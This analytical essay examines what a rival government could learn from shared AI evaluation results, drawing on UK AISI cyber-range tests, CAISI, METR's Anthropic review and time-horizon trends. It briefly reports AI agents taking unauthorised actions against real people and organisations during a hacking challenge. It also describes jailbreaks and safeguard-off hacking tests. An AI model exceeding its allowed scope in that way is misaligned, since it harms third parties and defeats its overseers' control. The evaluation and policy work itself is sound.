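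GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can usually break into this network. The result doesn't prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record if the runs were independent.

The conditions limit what follows for real networks, and UK AISI published those too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

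- The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.
- The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders and responding.
- It was smaller than most company networks, and had no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access.
- A setup error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

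The setup error and the lack of defenders made the task easier. The small network could have made it easier or harder, since it offered fewer ways in but also less to search. UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes every time may be able to do much more. It was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

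The test also shows how fast models are improving. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", an easier range that requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. About seven months later, two models had succeeded against a much harder network in every completed run.

The British publication covers much of the first three of the five things a government might share: a description of the method, scores, and a judgement about a threshold. On the threshold, UK AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The publication also gives a rival an independent check if it suspects OpenAI of exaggerating. If CAISI ran a similar test and gave Beijing the score, Beijing would mainly gain a second official opinion, which could still matter if it thinks Britain would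 skew its results to help an ally.

UK AISI is willing to publish its own mistakes, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that it deliberately slants its reports. In another post, it disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

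The United States doesn't control what Britain publishes. Even if Washington kept its own test results secret, Beijing could still read Britain's results for the same American models. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems and expects to test models from other companies on Zero Energy.

### What a rival can find out for itself

A rival can also test the released models itself. It can measure how well they write code, read Chinese or plan a long task, as well as their speed and cost. It can also use its own private tests, which may be more useful than anything Washington would share. For example, a Chinese ministry that wants to know whether an American model can find flaws in the ministry's own software would learn more from one test on that software than from a table of scores on browser flaws.

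Safeguards make the most dangerous abilities harder to measure. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra refuses many hacking requests, and OpenAI gives a less restricted version only to approved security users. Unless the rival gets around these limits, its own tests show only the minimum the model can do, and the true ability could be much greater. Results from a test with the safeguards off are therefore among the more valuable things a government could share, although Britain has already published such results for the two Astra models.

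The distillation that American agencies alleged in September 2026, and that China denied, would be another source of knowledge. A company that collects enough of a model's answers to train its own also learns what the original is good at. The public evidence doesn't settle how much any company took. OpenAI is acting as though the threat is real, since according to Mowshowitz the GPT-6.2 card lists stronger protections against distillation among the main safety changes.

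Even if the accusations are true, the Chinese government may not have everything that Chinese companies have learned. The American agencies thought the government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than that it received the results. Distillation also reveals only how a model responds to prompts. It wouldn't give a rival a government's test records or information about unreleased models.

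Stolen files could reveal both. OpenAI says it now encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts who can open them, so it evidently considers theft a serious risk. None of this shows whether a theft has happened, so an American official deciding what to share would have to estimate the chance that one has.

### What the United States can learn about Chinese models

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models privately and remove the safeguards. They also tend to explain how they built the models. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using about 2.8 million hours of chip time. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable figures for their leading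 models.

The Chinese companies have published much less about dangerous abilities. Their reports usually focus on coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The most substantial Chinese work on dangerous abilities has come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication, and concluded that none of the models had crossed its "red lines".

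CAISI has filled some of the gap by testing the Chinese models itself. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Later that year CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the American leaders.

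CAISI didn't need Beijing's cooperation or the developers' permission for any of this. China can't do the same with the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret. It has to rely on the models' public versions, their system cards, and tests by outsiders such as UK AISI.

Public tests of open-weight models also help the United States estimate its lead. The AI Security Institute found in internal tests in 2025 that these models, many of them Chinese, trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months. The gap was smaller in later tests, but the institute warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

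The United States cannot use open weights to study models that Chinese companies have not released, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed. Results from a Chinese government test of one of those models could be entirely new to the United States. A one-for-one exchange of scores might therefore look balanced but give the United States more new information than China, if the American score was for a model with a detailed system card and the Chinese score was for a model that outsiders had never tested.

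## What governments know that the public does not

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, gives this figure in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the same office in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that those agreements continue on updated terms.

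NIST didn't name the models or say how many were unreleased. CAISI also tests models after release, and NIST's wording doesn't make clear whether the 40 tests include those. Even so, the US government clearly has results on some models for which a rival probably had no system card.

### What a government tester gets

A rival can learn more from a test result on an unreleased model than from the same result a month after launch. In the earlier example, the rival wants to know whether an American model can break into a well-defended network. Suppose it has only the published trend to go on, and puts the chance at 80% for the next model. A test that is right 90% of the time would remove 0.36 bits of uncertainty, three times as much as when a convincing system card has already raised the rival's estimate to 95%. If either kind of mistake loses the rival 100 points, the test is worth 10 points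 rather than zero, as it was at 95%, because a "not able" result would lower the estimate to 31% and stop the rival from starting its defensive programme. Most of that advantage disappears once the developer publishes a card.

NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards to test, so refusals are less likely to hide what a model can do, as in the British tests of the two Astra models.

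The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which lets a government ask questions that no outsider could grade. For example, an examiner must know a secret fact about weapons design to check whether a model can work it out. A score from such a test is awkward to share because if the rival learns which answers counted as correct, it learns something about the weapon.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in testing and give feedback through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. A specialist in network intrusion can see that a failed attack was one step from working, while automatic scoring would give it a zero. System cards rarely include that kind of judgement.

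All of this concerns how a finished or nearly finished model behaves. In its announcement, NIST mentions "information-sharing" in general terms but doesn't say that CAISI receives training data, figures for computing power or records of how the developers do their research. Officials may have some of that through other channels, but the announcement isn't evidence that they do.

### A joint report beside a system card

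Two documents from December 2024 show what a government report could add to a system card when governments still published such reports. OpenAI released its o1 model with a system card on 5 December. Thirteen days later, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart published a joint report on tests they had run before the release.

In the system card, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 46% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges and 13% of professional-level ones, and it rated the model a low cyber risk. It compared o1 with its own earlier models. The American institute ran o1 on 40 public challenges alongside models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. o1 solved 45%, and the best of the other models solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any of the others had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

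The joint report gave readers a ranking across companies and a hint about where the new model was strong, but no reason to reject OpenAI's overall verdict. A rival could have reproduced the American tests itself, because those challenges were public and o1 was on sale, but some of the British challenges were private.

That added only a modest amount of information, and o1's hacking ability was modest by 2026 standards, so the example is a poor guide to the value of a result on an unreleased model today. It does suggest that when a released model has a detailed system card, a government test mainly adds a common scale.

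### How American testing went behind closed doors

Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026, section 3). The process is meant to assess AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides the threshold after consulting other officials. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, among others, but the order does not name CAISI, which is part of that department.

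Under the same section, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with foreign governments.

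A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. The instruction isn't public, and the evidence for it is that story, which relied on unnamed sources. Later accounts differ on how final the instruction was. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a pause in public reports while officials put the order into effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says only that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. It adds that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

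In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He attributed the instruction to reports he had seen. He also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments. But the order has the director decide which models are covered, and it doesn't specify who decides on sharing. No official reply is publicly known.

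The White House says it finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. On 4 August, officials went through it with AI companies and said they would not publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026; Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*; Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Some companies worried that firms that were not at the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. According to Axios, it is also unclear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

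A little of the content leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed but not open models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, and it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The threshold test for a model's hacking ability remains classified. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that this secrecy may be partly unavoidable, because a detailed test of offensive hacking could help attackers improve their own systems. That is a much stronger reason to withhold the test tasks than to withhold a list of participating agencies.

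On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, asked the administration how officials would decide that a model was a national-security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing four agencies because they have disclosed "almost no details" about who takes part, how they choose companies or what legal authority they rely on. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

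### What secrecy does to the value of a shared result

A rival can already read published findings, so a government that stops publishing has more new information to share. A CAISI score could therefore have been worthless as a diplomatic offering in 2025 and informative in 2026, even with the same test and model.

It is less clear how much the June instruction withheld from Beijing. The two CAISI reports that Budd cited as examples of its public work were about DeepSeek's models, which Chinese researchers can study themselves. But in 2025 CAISI tested American models alongside them, which put both countries' models on one scale. If CAISI no longer publishes such comparisons, Beijing loses a regular outside estimate of how far behind it is. It can still piece together its own estimate from system cards and British tests of the same American models, but that estimate would be less precise.

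While the NSA's threshold stays secret, Beijing would learn little from a single statement that an unreleased model was a covered frontier model, but it could work out the approximate threshold from a series of such statements. If Beijing heard that one released model was covered and a slightly weaker one was not, it could look up both in their system cards and conclude that the threshold lay between them. Each further statement would narrow the range. Beijing could then infer roughly how capable an unreleased model was at hacking just from hearing that it was covered, even though Washington had never shared a score.

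Publishing no test results can reduce the value of what a government shares later, because the results are less credible. When a tester publishes regularly, outsiders can check its numbers against their own experience of the released models, as Beijing can with UK AISI's reports. If CAISI publishes nothing, Beijing has less reason to believe that CAISI's tests are right 90% of the time, or that it passes on the true result. For a rival suspicious enough to ignore an unsupported claim, the lost credibility could outweigh the gain from secrecy. Washington could restore that credibility by sharing transcripts, which are harder to fake but would reveal far more than the score.

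### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a private organisation, provides the best public view of what can lie behind a published conclusion. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal records so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

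Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, and told it how much computing power was used to train models in each subject area. METR also interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the most useful items included the dates on which each model became available to most employees. METR didn't try out the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

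METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it.

| Question | METR's published answer | What readers can check |
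|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR | A trend in benchmark scores, but not most of the other evidence |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | Most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80% | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the main reasons |
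| Is anything about to stop it? | METR saw no bottleneck that would | Very little, since Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks |

The benchmark trend uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. A reader with only the published trend could therefore reasonably doubt that much had changed, but METR was more confident that it had because of evidence it can't show.

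Some of the most revealing data did become public. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. The index scores of newer, unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. A government that shared a few scores for unreleased models could similarly change a rival's view of the whole trend.

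Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In Guest and Williams's terms, the company was guarding against proliferation more than against capabilities disclosure. It let METR reveal to the public, and therefore to Beijing, that Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in pace, but withheld details that might help others do the same. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted material was commercially sensitive. That reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it. METR passed on the company's explanation without endorsing it, and warned that readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

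METR found a few of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. An official trying to tell a rival that a test exists without revealing its result would face the same problem. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. The most restricted covers when METR is testing an unreleased model and which developer it belongs to, as well as what the model can do. Only the researchers directly involved may know this information, and they use code names.

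A second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), allows a direct comparison because METR read both a private and a public version of the same report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

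The two versions don't contradict each other, and a rival that obtained the private one would have learned only how close the speed-up was to two. But two was the figure that mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for research dramatically accelerated by AI. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. When a public statement puts a model or a company just below a threshold, the unrounded number can be valuable to a rival even if it adds only a little precision.

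Anthropic had withheld this kind of evidence before. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal research tests and a survey of how staff used the models. When Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic credited human researchers rather than AI assistance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company's admission that its most direct evidence for this explanation was also the evidence it was least able to make public. Because the details were too sensitive to publish, Anthropic gave more of them only to outside reviewers.

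Outsiders can still reason from the conclusions left in a redacted report. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the published doubling in the overall pace of progress. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so getting two to three times the output with the same computing power takes four to nine times the work. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about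 ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

The estimate is rough, as Cotra says, and the polls are weak support because they measure how productive people feel. But a foreign analyst could make the same estimate. Anthropic's redactions protect its methods fairly well but do much less to hide the approximate scale of its advantage.

None of this shows what any government holds. METR is a private evaluator that studied one company at that company's invitation, and the company could refuse individual requests. METR read internal records but never ran the unreleased models. CAISI does run unreleased models, according to NIST, but may never have seen the records. Mowshowitz urges Congress to look at the full METR report and subpoena Anthropic, which would probably be unnecessary if lawmakers already had the material. METR may know more than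 the US government about how fast AI is improving itself at Anthropic. If so, the government has less to give away than its tests of unreleased models would suggest.

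## What a rival could infer about capability timelines

When a government shares a dated test result for an unreleased model, a rival learns that the model existed on that date and how capable it was. The rival can compare that result with the best released model's and estimate how many months ahead of it the unreleased model is. If the rival also knows how far its own models trail the best released model, it can add the two gaps to estimate how far behind the developer it is.

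To convert a score into months, the rival needs a scale on which models improve at a steady rate. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks it takes an average of their successful times as the task's length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to length. In symbols, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

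p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the horizon, since the chance of success is 50% when t = h, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

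METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the steady growth. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older tasks because too few of them were hard enough. The new set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of its human completion times are estimates. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors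 in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time also depends on the period measured. In January, METR (2026) put it at about 131 days for models since 2023 and at 196 days over the whole record.

Equal multiples of a time horizon do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, so this is less of a concern when comparing models at 27 and 54 hours.

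A more basic objection is that the hours are a poor guide to performance outside a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. According to Faisal's account, the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A rival that took "54 hours" to mean that the model could replace a week of an engineer's work would badly overrate the model.

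Test results are a more reliable guide to a model's lead in months than to the length, in hours, of the real tasks it can complete. If models improve steadily on both test tasks and real ones, a model that is four months ahead on test tasks is roughly four months ahead on real ones, even if the real tasks it can complete are far shorter. This doesn't hold if a developer trains heavily for the test.

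### A small surprise and a large one

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lead of an unreleased model over the best public one is

lead in months = 3.6 × log₂(unreleased horizon ÷ public horizon)

Suppose the best public model has just been released with a horizon of 27 hours, and the rival assumes that developers have a model for three months before releasing it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rival can estimate, before any government shares anything, that the developer's newest model should have a horizon of about 48 hours (27 × 2^(3/3.6)).

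If the US government shares a test result showing a 54-hour time horizon, that is double the public model's horizon. Because horizons double every 3.6 months, the new model is 3.6 months ahead. The rival had already assumed a three-month lead, so the result adds 0.6 months to its estimate.

A gap of 0.6 months between the rival's guess and the test result is probably noise. Suppose the guess has a standard error of two months, because lags vary, and the test has the same error, equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in hours. The two would then differ by at least 0.6 months more than 80% of the time, even if nothing unusual had happened. The rival should weight the two equally, and so move its estimate by only 0.3 months.

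Comparing results from different testers is less reliable. When METR tests both models on the same tasks, an error in the human times affects both horizons and largely cancels out. If METR tests the public model and CAISI tests the unreleased one, using its own tasks and its own estimates of how long people take, the error may not cancel. If only one horizon shifted by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the apparent lead would change by 4.3 months, seven times the surprise in the example.

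If the result were 216 hours, the horizon would be eight times the public model's. That increase takes three doublings, or 10.8 months, which is 7.8 months more than the expected three. With the same errors as before, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The rival would have to consider that the trend had broken, that the developer had been holding models back for much longer than three months, or that the test was faulty.

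AI capabilities sometimes advance much faster than forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes Cotra's mid-January 2026 forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after it with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, a gain that would take eight months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

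A rival that had received the Opus 4.6 result before the release would have been right to take it seriously, but not to rely on the exact number, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the same doubling time, the advance over Opus 4.5 could represent anywhere from about two weeks to two years of progress.

The rival also can't predict what will happen next from one surprising result. A developer whose model has a 216-hour horizon may have made a single jump and gone back to its old pace, or it may now be improving twice as fast. Six months later, its best model would have a horizon of about 690 hours in the first case and 2,200 in the second. The rival would need at least one more dated result to tell the two cases apart, so a government that agrees to share results every few months reveals the developer's pace as well as its lead.

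Outsiders are already trying to infer timelines from the few scores that METR published for Anthropic's unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) noticed that two unnamed models had the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Since scores were rising by 29 points a year, the gap was about three weeks of progress. dprkay also found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper line fitted the points quite well, but acknowledged that the error bars were very big.

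Days later, anyone could identify one of those models, a small example of the mosaic effect. In a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, METR (2026) disclosed that the version it had tested was the one its earlier report called "Model 3 Early".

### How long models stay unreleased

The 54-hour result implies a lead of 3.6 months over the public model, whatever lag the rival had assumed. How much of that lead surprises the rival depends almost entirely on that assumption.

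| Lag the rival assumes | Horizon it expects | Surprise from a 54-hour result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33 hours | 2.6 months further ahead |
| 3 months | 48 hours | 0.6 months further ahead |
| 6 months | 86 hours | 2.4 months less far ahead |

A rival that had assumed a six-month lag would be relieved, so sharing a strong result can make a developer look weaker than the rival had feared.

Estimates of the lag between a model's existence and its release range from weeks to months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) also gives a lag of months, but Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives weeks. Both estimates may be right, since lags differ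 between models and a model's existence can be dated from the end of its main training run or from the first version that staff could use.

Outside testers provide firmer dates. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before they appeared in the model's system card. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before it published its findings on 22 September (METR, 2026), so that model existed at least two weeks before that date. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release. These intervals are minimums, because a developer normally has a working model before it invites outside testers. They are compatible with a three-month lag but don't establish one.

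Companies keep some models internal for much longer. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers reported that the company would not release it for months. A rival can learn about an ability from such an announcement long before it can buy access to the model. AI Frontiers also expected the gap between internal and public models to widen, since a company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason not to sell that model to competitors.

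The same article suggested that CAISI should test models earlier in their development, which would give the government more warning of dangerous abilities. Earlier testing would also make each result more revealing to a rival, because the rival could learn more about the future from a test six months before release than from one three weeks before.

METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Testing takes at least one or two weeks, often with further delays, so the published trend always lags behind the models developers already have.

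### What is left after release

Once the model goes on sale, the rival no longer needs a government to tell it that the model exists. The amount of uncertainty that a test then removes is easy to work out if the errors follow the usual bell curve. It is

bits removed = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/τ²)

where σ is the standard error of the rival's current estimate of the lead and τ is that of the shared test. In the example, both are two months before the release, and the result removes half a bit. If the developer then publishes a system card with an equally good and independent measurement, σ falls to 1.4 months and the government's result would remove only 0.29 bits. If the rival goes on to run its own tests, with an error of one month, the figure drops to 0.11.

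The date of a government test can still be useful to a rival after the score has lost most of its value. Suppose Washington tells Beijing in December about a test it ran in June on a model released in October. Beijing can already test the model itself, but now it knows that the developer had the model by June, about four months before release. It can use that lag to make a better guess about the developer's next, unreleased model. A government that wants to share old results safely should therefore consider leaving out the test dates.

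An undated score for an unreleased model would be much harder to use. If the 54-hour score is two months old, the trend implies that the developer's latest model is now at about 79 hours, but the rival can't make that correction without knowing the test date.

### What developers have already said about what is coming

Public statements also reveal something about future capabilities. Examples include OpenAI's early warning about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and METR's 5 November report on the doubled pace at Anthropic.

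Anthropic went further five days later, on 10 November. It amended its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Naam describes this threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. It applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

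A rival has good reason to believe the statement in Anthropic's S-1, because American law makes a company liable for misleading investors in one. Anthropic therefore had much more to lose from exaggerating there than in a blog post. The filing discloses the direction and rough size of the change the company expects, but not when the models would arrive or how they score on any test.

If the US government told Beijing only that an unreleased Anthropic model was speeding up research, Beijing would learn little beyond what is already in the filing. A dated score could reveal more. For instance, it might show that Anthropic already had the model it was describing to investors as a future one.

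These disclosures have already changed the minds of people who follow AI closely. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called METR's findings about Anthropic a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. Davidson had not realised how good AI had become at research or how fast it was improving. A rival government's analysts can read the same report, so shared test results would probably surprise them less than they once might have.

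METR's published judgements also indicate what AI models cannot do yet. METR considered Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In METR's November tests, which included open-ended work, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. A rival therefore has some public evidence that fully automated AI research was still a little way off in the autumn.

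### What a rival would do with better timing

A more precise estimate of when a danger will arrive is useful to a rival only if it would change the rival's schedule. Suppose a rival government thinks its networks will need new defences once models with a 100-hour horizon are on the market, and that these defences take four months to build. On the public trend, such a model would go on sale in about 6.8 months, so the rival can wait about 2.8 months before starting. The 54-hour result brings the date forward by at most 0.6 months, so the work can still wait. The 216-hour result means that a model well past the 100-hour level already exists and, after a normal lag, will be on sale within three months, so the rival would finish late even if it started at once.

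A rival might also speed up its own AI programme or try to steal the model. AI Frontiers points out that a country trying to reach the cutting edge by stealing models has to take them before their release. From a test result with a date, the rival would learn that there is a model worth stealing and roughly how long it has to steal it.

Theories disagree about whether better information about timing makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) presents the classic pessimistic model, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner took care s, the chance of a disaster is 1 − s. The model also varies the enmity between teams, and at maximum enmity a team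 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The paper models two teams with maximum enmity, each with a skill level that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either skill level, both choose care of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both levels are public, the leader takes only as much care as the size of its lead, because with any more the other team could cut its own care and overtake. The lead averages a third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%, and in a very close race disaster is almost certain. The paper concludes that danger rises the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own.

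An official exchange would add less information, however, because a government usually knows its own country's capabilities reasonably well. In the two-team example, a team that knows only its own skill takes care equal to half that skill. The more skilled team wins, with an average skill of two-thirds, so its average care is again a third and the chance of disaster is 67%. Revealing the other side's skill does not change the average risk, but it makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer.

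Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax the assumption that the fastest team always wins. In their model, better performance improves a team's odds of finishing first, but the size of the improvement can vary. Disclosure raises the danger only when a small lead greatly improves those odds. If luck mostly decides the winner, the speed gained by cutting corners is hardly worth the added risk of disaster, even for a team that has just learned it is slightly behind.

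The disagreement is about how decisive a small lead in AI would be. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow, which favours the pessimistic model. Davidson considers that somewhat more likely after METR's report but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. The models also assume a coherent actor on each side, which fits the United States poorly because several competing companies, rather than the government that would share the result, make most of the choices about safety there.

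There is little evidence about how people behave in races, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads to less safe development. A test result that showed Beijing to be further behind than it had thought might therefore do more harm than one that showed the gap to be smaller.

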